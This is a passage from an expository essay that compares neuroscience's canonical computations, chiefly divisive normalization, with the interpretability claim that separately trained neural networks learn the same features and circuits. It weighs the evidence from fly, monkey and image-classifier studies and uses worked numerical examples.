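# Canonical neural computations and the claim that neural networks learn the same features and circuits

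## What the two claims say, and what counts as the same computation

A canonical neural computation is an operation that nervous systems apply in many places and to many problems, such as adding up weighted inputs or dividing one signal by the sum of its neighbours. Neuroscientists have proposed a short list of such operations, with evidence from animals as different as flies and monkeys. Researchers who study the internals of artificial neural networks make a similar claim, which they call universality, that separately trained networks form analogous internal parts. If either claim is right, studying one brain area or one model helps us understand others. But the two claims concern different things, and we need to decide what would have to recur before we can weigh the evidence for them.

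### Operations that brains reuse

A neuron is a cell that signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Physiologists usually summarise its activity as a firing rate, in spikes per second. A sensory neuron responds only to stimuli within its receptive field, which is a patch of the visual field or skin, or a band of sound frequencies.

In 2012, Matteo Carandini and David Heeger described a canonical neural computation as a standard module that performs one basic operation and that the brain applies in a variety of contexts. They added that different circuits and mechanisms can perform the same computation, perhaps depending on which components are available in each brain region or species. Their idea therefore differs from the older idea of a canonical microcircuit, a pattern of wiring that seems to repeat across regions of the cerebral cortex.

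They treated two cases as established, linear filtering and exponentiation. Linear filtering computes a response as a weighted sum of inputs, and it at least approximately describes stages of vision, hearing and touch. Exponentiation is a form of thresholding in which weak inputs produce very little output and strong inputs produce a lot. It operates in single neurons and in whole networks, for instance in the mechanism that triggers eye and limb movements.

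Carandini and Heeger mainly argued for a third case, divisive normalization, which divides a neuron's driving input by a constant plus the pooled activity of many neurons. Physiologists introduced it in the early 1990s to explain recordings from the primary visual cortex, and have since fitted it to the fruit fly's sense of smell and to the way monkey neurons encode the value of a reward. Carandini and Heeger also listed, without arguing for them, recurrent amplification, associative learning rules, coincidence detection, population vectors (reading a quantity off the combined activity of many neurons) and constrained trajectories in dynamical systems. They left open how normalization relates to gain modulation, in which one set of signals multiplies or divides a neuron's response to another set. The simpler forms of normalization are a special case of gain modulation.

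Carandini and Heeger proposed that normalization is common because it is useful. They rejected the explanation that it results from some common piece of wiring, because different systems seem to produce it by different means. Later theory has kept to this position. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* treats normalization as a description at the level of computation, which various mechanisms can implement, and works out one such mechanism based on recurrent amplification.

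### Parts that trained networks share

Each unit in an artificial neural network computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before it and passes the result through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose layers also contain attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. The weights start random, and a training run adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit the data. The random starting point is the run's seed. Models that differ only in seed have the same architecture and training data.

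So linear filtering and a kind of thresholding recur in all such networks because engineers put them there. Engineers also build a normalization step into transformers, but they do not specify what the weights come to do. Mechanistic interpretability studies this by trying to work out, from a network's weights and activity, how its parts produce its behaviour.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks and labelled them speculative. They took as precedent the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839 and got the last one badly wrong. Their first claim was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. The second was that weights connect features into circuits. The third, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

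In this research, a feature is a number computed from the input that usually tracks some describable property, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single unit carries a feature, but often none does. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are fixed combinations of units. They often use a sparse autoencoder to find these directions. This is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable task. Researchers test whether a circuit does what they think by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's activity and seeing what the system then fails to do.

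The word "feature" is less clearly defined than this suggests. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, remark that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to give. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) offers an alternative definition, that features are whatever a network would represent with individual neurons if it had enough of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to causally affect how the model handles it. Two models could easily share a feature in the loose sense of 2020 but not in this stricter sense.

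Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, that they had seen in several vision models. If universality held in the strongest sense, they imagined that researchers could fill in a "periodic table of visual features" across models. Brains might share some of these features, and if an artificial network led biologists to a feature they had not known about, that would be extremely strong evidence for universality. If universality was mostly false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared this to biology in a world where each species had its own set of organelles and a general science of cells would have little to offer. They also allowed for intermediate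 cases, where some lessons transfer between models and others do not.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that without universality, the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed, since each network could have its own procedure for the same task. This seems overstated. A circuit traced correctly in one model still explains that model even if others work differently, though tracing it would no longer reduce the work needed on the next model. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives a better version of the worry. If small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one task, a single large model may contain many unrelated circuits for that task at once, which would make even that one model hard to explain fully.

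Whether universality holds also matters in practice. Chughtai and colleagues point out that much interpretability work uses tiny models because they are easy to analyze, and that if universality is false, researchers should focus on automated tools that work directly on the models people care about. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) adds a warning about using networks to learn about the world. If a team trains a model on data about a disease and finds a circuit in it, the team should not treat that circuit as an account of the disease until it reappears in repeated training runs from different seeds.

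### Four levels of sameness

If two pocket calculators agree on every product up to 12 × 12, they give the same *responses*, at least to the inputs anyone has tried. One of them might still contain only a stored table of those products, in which case it would fail on 13 × 13.

Suppose instead that both return the right product for any two numbers that fit on the display. Then they perform the same *computation*, meaning that the same rule takes inputs to outputs in both. They run different *algorithms* if they reach the product by different steps, for example if one adds 12 to itself seven times while the other does long multiplication digit by digit. Two machines that both do long multiplication can still differ in *mechanism*, meaning their parts and wiring, if one uses transistors and the other uses gears.

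Two machines that match at one of these levels also match at every level above it. If their parts and wiring are identical, they will run the same steps, follow the same rule and give the same responses. Matching responses, which are the easiest for researchers to measure, don't guarantee a match at any other level.

Both fields run into trouble because a match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at another. Olah and colleagues note that the activity of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector might be highly correlated even though the two are importantly different features. They would look like one feature across ordinary photographs, and separating them would take something like a picture of a fur coat. Olah and colleagues therefore hold their own claim to a strict standard, which requires showing first that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and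 then that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. If Carandini and Heeger are right about normalization, the fly and the monkey perform the same computation through different mechanisms.

Disagreements about artificial networks can also arise because the two sides are describing different levels. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on identical data to do clock-face addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder) had learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* examined the shapes that networks' activations form on the same task and concluded that all the architectures it covered use the same class of shapes. The two descriptions are less opposed than they sound, because circuits can differ in their details and still belong to one class.

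Another proposal fits the four levels awkwardly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the 2020 hypothesis lacks a testable specification, and suggests that two models trained from different seeds have learned the same features if some rotation of one model's activation space lines its feature directions up with the other's. There is good reason to allow for rotation, because no axis has special status in the main channel that runs through a transformer. One can rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. The proposal predicts that, after alignment, activation statistics should look alike across seeds while the raw weights still look different. The paper's results from a two-layer transformer and from Pythia-70m, a small language model, agree with this.

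Such a match is stronger evidence when it involves more features. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so thousands of directions at various angles can be matched this way only if their angles agree. A few mutually perpendicular directions can always be rotated onto any other set of the same number of mutually perpendicular directions, so a match between two such sets is guaranteed.

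### Weak and strong universality

Interpretability researchers draw a coarser distinction about how much must recur across models. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their own small networks fit weak universality, because all of them used the same general method for the task, but networks that differed only in random seed built it from different components.

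*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* states both versions as formal hypotheses and suggests that the seed, the architecture, and the training settings might make solutions vary within the family. It too finds evidence for the weak version and not the strong one, but this is hardly independent support because the work it cites is Chughtai and colleagues' own.

In the most recent broad assessment, Barez and colleagues count universality among the field's core hypotheses, none of which they regard as rigorously proven. They say that attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, tasks and scales support weak universality, but that strong universality has less support. Researchers usually argue for strong universality with similarity metrics, which score how alike two models' internal activity is over a set of inputs, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

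This verdict needs two caveats. First, Barez and colleagues define the two claims slightly differently. In their survey, weak universality means shared algorithms or recurring computational patterns, and strong universality means that internal representations converge. A feature that recurs across models therefore supports their weak claim, whereas under the 2023 definition it would look more like part of the strong claim. Second, a similarity metric compares responses, so even a robust score would be weak evidence that two models share a circuit. Chughtai and colleagues had already objected that networks may learn similar features in different ways.

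The range of models covered by the claim has changed along with the definitions. The 2020 claim was about models and tasks in general. Most later statements restrict it to similar networks with similar tasks or data. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* examines the narrowest version of the question, whether two teams using the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads. A positive answer would not establish whether the 2020 claim is true.

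### A claim about computations and a claim about circuits

Carandini and Heeger's claim is about computations, and they expected mechanisms to vary. Olah and colleagues' claim is about features and circuits, and a circuit includes its weights, which are part of the mechanism. Two systems that perform the same computation through different mechanisms are therefore a normal case of a canonical computation but a counterexample to strong universality.

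Restating universality as a claim about the computations of whole networks would leave almost nothing to discover. Two image classifiers that have learned the same labels to the same accuracy follow nearly the same input-output rule on those images because training pushed both towards it. Nobody trained the fly's olfactory system and the monkey's visual cortex on a common set of answers, so it is informative when one equation describes both. In artificial networks, the informative comparisons are between parts. They test whether a unit or direction in one model follows the same rule as one in another, and whether the connections around the two match.

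The two claims also differ in what recurs. Normalization applies the same division whether the inputs represent odours, light or rewards, while a curve detector is defined by what it detects. The closest thing in interpretability to a canonical computation is probably the motif, an abstract pattern that appears in many circuits, such as detecting left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then merging the two. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes motifs, which repeat within one network, from universality, which is repetition across networks. Neuroscientists who call normalization canonical mean both that it recurs across areas of one brain and that it recurs across species.

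It is therefore risky for either field to use the other's evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites similar neural structures and functions in different species as support for strong universality. Similar structures might support that claim, but similar functions do not if different circuits can produce them, as is the case with normalization. The canonical microcircuit is a better biological match for shared circuits, and the fact that normalization is widespread is not evidence that such a microcircuit exists.

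## Fitting the same equations to recordings from many nervous systems

Most of the evidence that normalization is canonical comes from curve fitting. Researchers fit an equation to the responses of neurons in one place, then check whether the same equation fits the responses of neurons elsewhere. The practice began in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Physiologists usually probe V1 with gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark bars. A grating's contrast runs from 0%, a uniform grey, to 100%, where the dark bars are black. Most V1 neurons respond best to gratings at one orientation.

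### Where the linear model of V1 fell short

About half of the neurons in V1 are simple cells, and for a long time the leading account treated them as linear filters of the light that had recently fallen on their receptive fields. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1999) explain the appeal of this account in *Linearity and Gain Control in V1 Simple Cells*. A linear cell's response to two stimuli shown together is the sum of its responses to each one alone, so an experimenter could light up the pixels of a screen one at a time, record the response to each, and predict the cell's response to any image.

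The model needed one correction from the start, because firing rates cannot go below zero. Some neurons in the retina fire steadily at rest and can signal a negative sum by firing less, but simple cells are nearly silent at rest, so a negative sum leaves them silent.

With that correction, the linear model explained most of what was known about the cells' preferences for position, size, orientation and direction of motion. For example, a cell can prefer one direction of motion if the map of its positive and negative weights shifts sideways over time. A pattern that drifts in the same direction at the right speed stays lined up with the map and produces a strong response, while a pattern that drifts the other way crosses positive and negative weights whose effects largely cancel.

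But some observations didn't fit the linear theory. Doubling the contrast of a grating should double a linear cell's response, but the responses of real simple cells level off at high contrasts. Simple cells also show cross-orientation suppression, in which the response to a preferred grating drops when a second grating is laid over it at right angles. The second grating evokes no response on its own, so adding it wouldn't change a linear cell's response. Tolhurst and Heeger (1997) wrote in *Comparison of contrast-normalization and threshold models of the responses of simple cells* that almost every study of linearity in the cat's simple cells had found systematic mismatches with the theory.

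Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that V1 cells inhibit one another, so that each cell's response is scaled relative to the overall contrast of the image. He tested the idea against published recordings and claimed that it explained significantly more of them than the older model did. Carandini and colleagues credit the original proposal to Robson in 1988. Physiologists already had a formula for how responses level off as contrast increases. According to Louie and Glimcher (2019), in *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*, the real advance was to put the activity of a pool of neurons into the denominator of that formula. With this change, a stimulus that does not drive a cell can still suppress it.

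The new model kept the linear filter. Heeger (1993) attributed a cell's preference for one direction of motion to this linear stage, and the departures from linearity in the cell's responses to the processing that follows it.

### The equation and an invented example

In its basic form the normalization equation is

R_j = γ D_j^n / (σ^n + Σ_k D_k^n)

R_j is the response of neuron j, and D_j is its driving input, which in a sensory neuron is usually the output of a linear filter. The sum in the denominator runs over the normalization pool, which normally includes neuron j itself. The exponent n boosts strong inputs more than weak ones, and γ sets the neuron's maximum response. The constant σ prevents division by zero and equals the driving input that produces half the maximum response when no other neuron in the pool is active. The equation therefore includes both linear filtering (in D) and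 exponentiation (in n).

A hypothetical neuron with γ = 100 spikes per second, n = 2 and σ = 20% contrast illustrates the effect of the division. A test grating has the neuron's preferred orientation, and a mask grating at right angles to it drives only the neuron's neighbours. If each grating's drive equals its contrast in percent, the response is 100 × test² / (20² + test² + mask²).

A 20% test alone gives 100 × 400/800, or 50 spikes per second. A 40% mask adds 1,600 to the denominator and lowers the response to about 17. An 80% test alone gives about 94, and the same mask lowers it only to about 76.

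Now suppose the mask worked in some other way that also cut the response to the 20% test from 50 to 17. The table gives each rule's predicted responses in spikes per second.

| What the 40% mask does | 20% test | 80% test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no mask) | 50 | 94 |
| Adds to the denominator (normalization) | 17 | 76 |
| Subtracts a fixed amount from the response | 17 | 61 |
| Multiplies the response by a fixed fraction | 17 | 31 |
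| Subtracts a fixed amount from the contrast | 17 | 92 |

An experimenter could not tell these rules apart using the 20% test alone, but could do so easily with the 80% test. Under normalization, the mask has the same effect as raising σ from 20% to about 45%. This shifts the whole response curve towards higher contrasts, so a strong enough test can overcome the suppression. This is why the useful experiments vary the strength of both stimuli over a wide range.

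### A fly's sense of smell

The fruit fly allows much better control over this experiment than the visual cortex. Each receptor neuron in its antenna carries one type of odour receptor. All neurons with the same receptor send signals to the same small compartment of the antennal lobe, the next stage of the system. A projection neuron there receives direct input from one compartment and inhibition from the others.

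Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, used this layout to vary the direct input and the inhibition separately. They identified "private" odours, which each activate a single receptor type. They also used a "public" odour, pentyl acetate, which activates many receptor types but not those that feed the projection neurons under study. The private odour corresponds to the test grating and pentyl acetate to the mask.

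They used private odours alone to measure how a projection neuron's firing depends on the firing of its own receptor neurons. Fitting these measurements gave the maximum response and the half-maximum constant, and an exponent of 1.5 fitted best. They then mixed private and public odours at various concentrations to make 20 stimuli for a compartment called VM7, and did the same for another called DL5. They kept the two constants fixed, so the strength of suppression was the only free parameter for each concentration of pentyl acetate.

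A model with a term added to the denominator fitted the data better than one that scaled the neuron's output or either of two subtractive models. This is because pentyl acetate suppressed responses to weak private odours proportionally more than responses to strong ones (see the table).

Olsen and colleagues then found that the suppression term grew in direct proportion to the total activity of the receptor neurons, which they estimated from the electrical field in the antenna. They could therefore measure even the last free number in the model. They took odours not used to build the model, measured the direct input and total activity for each, and calculated how the projection neurons should respond. The calculation accounted for 95% of the variance in VM7's responses and 87% in DL5's.

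This was a demanding test of the equation, because the experimenters measured both the numerator and the denominator and predicted new data without refitting. The main limitation is that the full test covered only two compartments, VM7 and DL5, and VM7 was more sensitive to the inhibition. *Slow presynaptic mechanisms that mediate adaptation in the olfactory pathway of Drosophila* describes a slower process that also adjusts these neurons, tuning each channel to the mean and variance of its own recent input, and treats it as complementary to normalization.

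### Light, contrast and competing gratings

Photoreceptors in the retina give a very similar set of curves. In recordings from a turtle's cone cell, a brighter background shifts the response curve towards higher light intensities, as a mask shifts the curve of the invented neuron. The same equation fits the cone's responses, with an exponent of 1 and the background intensity as the extra term in the denominator.

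The light at one spot is I = B(1 + C), where B is the background intensity and C is the local contrast. When B is much larger than σ, the response γI/(σ + I + B) is approximately γ(1 + C)/(2 + C). This no longer depends on B, so doubling all the light in a scene leaves the response nearly unchanged. For small contrasts, the response rises roughly in proportion to C.

This case stretches the definition, though, because much of the eye's adaptation to light takes place inside single photoreceptors. The divisor there is mostly an average over recent time, not the pooled activity of many neurons.

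Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1997) carried out the main direct test in V1, in *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*. They recorded from simple cells in anaesthetised monkeys while showing very large sets of gratings, alone and superimposed. They derived formulas for the model's responses to these stimuli, and reported in their later chapter that the formulas fitted the recordings well. Their model extended the basic equation, which does not include time, because responses to high-contrast gratings also arrive sooner.

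Varying the orientation of a grating helps show whether a neuron's responses level off because of division or because the neuron has reached its maximum firing rate. A grating at a poor orientation evokes weak firing at every contrast, so the neuron should be well below its maximum rate. Yet its response levels off at about the same contrast as it does for the preferred orientation. Division predicts this because the pool contains neurons with all orientation preferences, so its activity depends only on contrast. The lecture slides *V1 Computational Theory* report a related result for moving gratings, in which the ratio of a neuron's responses to its preferred and non-preferred directions stays constant over the full range of contrasts.

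Neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals from the retina to V1, provide similar evidence. As contrast increases, their responses level off most strongly for the largest gratings, even though large gratings evoke weaker firing than small ones. If a ceiling on the firing rate were the cause, responses would level off most strongly for small gratings.

Normalization also makes a prediction that is harder to derive from other models. A second grating that drives a neuron a quarter as well as its preferred grating should excite the neuron when shown alone. When shown with the preferred grating, it adds a little to the numerator and a lot to the denominator, so it should suppress the response once the preferred grating's contrast is high enough. With an exponent of 1 and σ at 20% contrast, that threshold is about 7%. Recordings from V1 neurons do show the same stimulus switching from excitation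 to suppression in this way.

V1 neurons also respond less when a grating extends beyond the central part of their receptive field, and that central part seems to grow when contrast is low. Using data from 19 macaques, Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) showed that an excitatory centre and a suppressive surround of fixed size can produce this effect if their sensitivities change. The normalization pool may still vary in extent, since *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* reports that signals from other cortical areas widen it.

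All of these tests look at neurons one at a time. In 2009 Busse, Wade and Carandini fitted the equation to the responses of a whole V1 population to two gratings shown together at right angles. With the invented constants, two gratings at 50% contrast each cut the response of the neurons tuned to the other from 86 spikes per second to 46, so the population's response is close to the average of its responses to each grating alone. If one grating has 50% contrast and the other 10%, the response to the strong one barely changes (86 to 83), while the response to the weak one falls from 20 to about 3. The recordings showed this winner-take-all pattern. A weak grating that evoked a clear response alone evoked almost none when shown with a strong one.

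### Hearing, combined senses and the value of a reward

Outside vision the tests get thinner, and the quantities in the equation become more of a modelling choice.

Neurons in the auditory cortex respond much like those in the visual cortex. Their responses rise with the contrast of a sound (how much its level varies across frequency and time) and level off when contrast is high. Adding a noise that evokes no response by itself reduces the response to a sound that does. The normalization equation fits these effects quantitatively, and researchers have found similar divisive effects in the owl midbrain.

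Some neurons in monkey area MST combine what the animal sees with signals from the balance organs in its inner ear to estimate which way it is moving. In the normalization account, the numerator is each neuron's own weighted sum of the two inputs, and the denominator pools activity driven by both. This explains why the neurons give more weight to whichever cue is stronger, and why combining two cues helps most when both are weak. It might also explain why input from a neuron's less preferred sense can excite the neuron when it arrives alone but suppress it when combined with the other input. That would be the same reversal that V1 shows with gratings.

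The furthest extension of the normalization equation is to the value of rewards. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the monkey's parietal cortex, fire before eye movements to a particular place. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher reported in 2011 that their firing rises with the amount of juice offered for looking there and falls with the amount offered for looking elsewhere. The normalization equation described the responses to various combinations of rewards well, and this time the comparison included rival equations. Normalization fitted better than equations that used only the target's absolute value and equations that computed relative value by some other rule.

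The absolute-value model was bound to fail because it has no term for the other targets. Normalization also fit better than the other relative-value rules, which is a more informative comparison. But the experimenters used the amount of juice they had set as the neuron's driving input in the equation, rather than measuring that input as Olsen and colleagues did in the fly. The fit therefore shows how the neurons' firing depends on the rewards on offer, but it provides less evidence about whether these neurons carry out the division.

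*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* lists touch, working memory and decision-making among the domains where researchers have since applied the model. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, extended the evidence from cats and monkeys to awake mice, using calcium imaging (which makes active cells light up) and electrodes. The degree of normalization varied across neurons about as much as it does in cats and macaques. However, they define normalization loosely, as any departure from a plain sum of the responses to two stimuli, and several of the rules in the table above would meet that definition.

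### How one model reconciled conflicting results on attention

When a monkey attends to a stimulus, neurons in its visual cortex that respond to the stimulus usually fire more. Laboratories disagreed about the form of this increase. Some found a change in contrast gain, where attention acts as if the stimulus had a higher contrast. This raises the response at medium contrasts but has almost no effect once the response has levelled off. Others found a change in response gain, where attention multiplies the response by roughly the same factor at every contrast. Still others found a mixture of the two.

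In Reynolds and Heeger's 2009 normalization model of attention, attention multiplies the driving input before the division. The effect looks like contrast gain or response gain depending on how much of the normalization pool receives the same boost.

The invented neuron can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose attention doubles the squared driving input. If the stimulus is small and attention is spread broadly, attention also boosts everything active in the pool. This changes the contrast gain, so the response to a 20% grating rises from 50 to 67, but the response to an 80% grating rises only from 94 to 97.

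With a large grating, the surrounding region might add nine times the neuron's own squared drive to the pool. If attention is confined to the centre, the surround gets no boost. Attention then raises the response to the 20% grating from about 9 to 17, and the response to the 80% grating from about 10 to 18. Both responses grow by a factor of about 1.8, which is a change in response gain.

So the experiments may have conflicted because they used different stimulus sizes and encouraged different spreads of attention. This explanation could easily be given after the fact for any pair of results, especially since an experimenter cannot directly see how widely an animal is attending. The model is more convincing because it predicts which combination of size and spread should give which result, and a behavioural experiment that varied both confirmed the predictions.

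Research on attention has also produced some alternatives to the normalization equation. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* notes that several earlier studies of monkeys showed that a weighted average could account for the response to several stimuli at once, but did not test normalization directly. A more recent study of monkey areas selective for object categories found that in many cases the neurons followed the stronger stimulus instead of averaging. Normalization predicts averaging in some conditions and winner-take-all in others, as the two pairs of gratings showed. Predicting both supports the model only where the strengths of the stimuli, fixed in advance, determine which should appear.

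### Linear filtering and exponentiation

Linear filtering has the longer record. *Canonical Neural Computation* (2009) lists V1, area MT (a visual area concerned with motion), the touch area of the cortex, and the auditory cortex as places where a linear receptive field describes neurons' responses well. It is the report of a workshop in Florence organised by Heeger, Simoncelli, Reynolds and Carandini, so most of its cautions come from people sympathetic to the idea.

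One of those cautions is that the linear filter that best fits a neuron changes with the stimuli used to measure it. If the neuron were truly linear, researchers would recover the same filter from any set of stimuli. The workshop's participants explained that fitting a linear filter to a nonlinear neuron amounts to approximating a curve with a straight line, and the best line depends on which part of the curve the stimuli cover. In the auditory cortex, even the best-fitting filter only roughly approximates the response.

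The invented neuron does this as well. A laboratory that used 20% contrast gratings would measure 2.5 spikes per second for each percent of contrast, while one that used 80% gratings would measure about 1.2. Both measurements would be correct, but each would give bad predictions for the other laboratory's stimuli.

Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so nearly any system will seem to perform a weighted sum when the stimuli are weak. Finding approximate linearity in one more brain area is therefore not very surprising. A linear fit is more impressive when a filter measured with one kind of stimulus predicts the response to another. For example, maps made with flashed spots or bars can predict which direction of motion a simple cell prefers.

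Models that apply a linear filter followed by a simple nonlinearity leave much of the neural response to natural images unexplained. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* compared such models with one that adds normalization, and the model with normalization better predicted how macaque V1 neurons responded to natural images.

Exponentiation has drawn less attention, perhaps because it is less surprising. The voltage inside a neuron rises and falls smoothly, but the neuron fires only when the voltage passes a threshold. Random fluctuations blur this threshold, so the average firing rate is roughly a power of the input. Measured exponents in V1 range from about 1 to 3.5 and average about 2. Exponentiation sharpens a neuron's preferences. If one orientation provides twice the input of another, squaring makes the response to it four times as large.

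In the network that triggers eye movements, recurrent excitation (neurons exciting one another in loops) lets activity grow until it crosses a threshold and the movement begins. It is reasonable to call this the same computation as a single neuron's threshold if the claim is only about the general shape of the input-output curve, not a particular exponent.

### What counts as a change in gain

Gain modulation is the loosest of these cases. The classic examples come from the parietal cortex, where many neurons respond to light at one place on the retina. The direction of the animal's gaze changes the size of that response but not the preferred place. Physiologists call this a gain field. In effect, the neuron multiplies a visual signal by an eye-position signal, and later stages can combine the outputs of many such neurons to compute where an object is relative to the head.

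Normalization is pure gain modulation only if the pool leaves out the neuron's own input. A mask then multiplies the neuron's response by the same factor whatever the test stimulus. The pool normally includes that input, so the factor changes with the test stimulus. In the worked example, the mask cut one response to a third and another only to about four fifths. A gain field does not have to be normalization either, because gaze direction is a separate signal that can increase a response as well as reduce it.

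At the Florence workshop, the theorist Frances Chance asked, "What is gain?" *Canonical Neural Computation* reports that the answer seemed to vary widely and often depended on a particular experimental procedure or set of stimuli. The participants thought the same was true of "gain control", "adaptation" and "normalization", which had many definitions but no universal form.

This distinction matters when counting cases, because adding to the denominator and scaling the output are both usually called changes in gain. Researchers who tested only weak stimuli would describe them identically. Olsen and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the strength of the direct input. Otherwise, they could still have reported truthfully that other odours reduce the gain of a projection neuron. Gain modulation probably does occur all over the brain, but a claim that it recurs is not very informative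 until someone specifies which quantities are multiplied.

### How much the fits can bear

An equation with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost anything, so the number of parameters in this one matters. The basic form has only three. Researchers have since added a baseline for spontaneous firing, separate exponents in the numerator and denominator, averaging over recent time, and an individual weight for each member of the pool. The weights are the most worrying addition because their number grows with the size of the pool.

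The additions also make "the same equation" an imprecise description. The basic equation raises each input to the power n and then adds it to the pool, while Olsen and colleagues' version adds up the receptor neurons' activity and raises the total to the power 1.5. If the total is raised to that power, a single input of strength 100 and ten inputs of strength 10 both contribute 1,000 to the denominator. If each input is raised to that power first, the single input still contributes 1,000, but the ten weak ones together contribute only about 316. The fly and the monkey therefore share a family of equations, but it is an open question whether they share the same equation within that family. Answering it would take stimuli that vary how widely activity is spread while keeping the total constant.

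Louie and Glimcher describe what recurs across brains as an algorithm. They use the word to mean the transformation from inputs to outputs, not the steps that produce it, so their claim is about the computation. Even at that level, the evidence for similar computations is stronger than the evidence for identical ones.

The saturating curve in the equation is also common outside the brain. Louie and Glimcher point out that it is analogous to the Michaelis-Menten formula, which biochemists use for the speed of an enzyme-catalysed reaction. When a second molecule competes for the same site on the enzyme, its concentration adds a term to the denominator, as a mask does. Finding this curve in a new brain area therefore suggests that inputs compete for some limited capacity there. This is a real finding, but a weaker one than finding a standard module that brains reuse.

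Some of the clearest problems for the normalization model come from V1, where it was first developed. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted the weights of the normalization pool to the data. The resulting model did better than linear models but worse than deep convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of learned filters. Within the receptive field, features were normalized most by features of similar orientation, whereas the usual explanation of cross-orientation suppression relies on a pool with little or no orientation preference. *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* cites other evidence that similar features normalize each other more.

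A single equation probably does not describe all of V1. Recordings from different layers of macaque V1 show suppression that differs in spatial scale, orientation preference and timing. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* concludes that studies often wrongly assume a single normalization process for all neurons in an area. If V1 has several, then saying that V1 and another area both normalize does not specify which of V1's processes the other area has.

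Researchers tried the normalization equation mostly where they had seen responses level off or stimuli suppress one another, so it was likely to fit. That is a sensible way to explore, but we can't estimate how common normalization is from a list of successes unless we also know how many areas researchers tested where the equation didn't fit. The Florence participants left open whether the auditory cortex performs a fundamentally different computation from the visual cortex, and what the canonical computations outside the senses might be.

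Finally, several entries on the list may not be independent. Neurons in area MT show the kind of suppression that normalization predicts, and a successful model of MT includes its own normalization stage. But MT receives much of its input from V1. If an MT neuron only added up the outputs of V1 neurons like the invented one, its response to a 20% test would also fall by two thirds when the mask appeared, even though no division took place in MT. This is hard to distinguish from a second round of normalization using recordings from MT alone. The same doubt applies along the whole pathway from the retina through the thalamus and V1 to MT, and to any area that takes its input from these. It does not apply to the comparison between the monkey's visual cortex and the fly's antennal lobe, because neither feeds the other. One careful experiment on a fly is therefore stronger evidence that the computation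 recurs than several more fits along the monkey's visual pathway.

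## Matching features across separately trained networks

Researchers who compare artificial networks can give two of them the same inputs and record every unit in both. They therefore look for pairs of units or directions, one in each network, that respond to the same inputs, and rarely fit an equation the way physiologists do.

### Convergent learning in image classifiers

The idea that separately trained networks learn the same features was called convergent learning before Olah and colleagues included it among their three claims. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in random seed. All four reached similar accuracy (between 58.65% and 58.84%), and the researchers examined whether they had also learned the same features.

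Li and colleagues correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another network over a large set of images, and kept the best match. A correlation of 1 means the activity of two units rises and falls in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17% of units in the first layer had no match above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers before falling to 75% in the fifth.

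A unit can lack a match even when the other network has the same feature. For example, one network might use six units to cover the range of human faces while another uses five, so pairing them one to one leaves a unit over. To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty for using many of them. The predictions worked fairly well in the first two layers, using an average of 4.7 units in the first and 2.5 in the second. They worked poorly in the deeper layers even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

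They concluded that the networks shared small subspaces but not the individual units that span them. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Two surveyors could map the same field, one measuring distances north and east and the other measuring distances northeast and northwest. The surveyors share no axis, but either one's measurements can be converted exactly into the other's.

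### Curve detectors in several vision models

Olah and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in 2020. They studied a few features closely in one model, InceptionV1, and then looked for them in other networks.

Their main example was a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. They gave seven arguments that these units really detect curves. Four concern responses:

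- Images optimised to excite a unit contain curves.
- The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected orientation.
- It responds as expected to artificial curves, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
- When the experimenters rotate a photograph, the unit gradually stops responding and its neighbour in the family starts.

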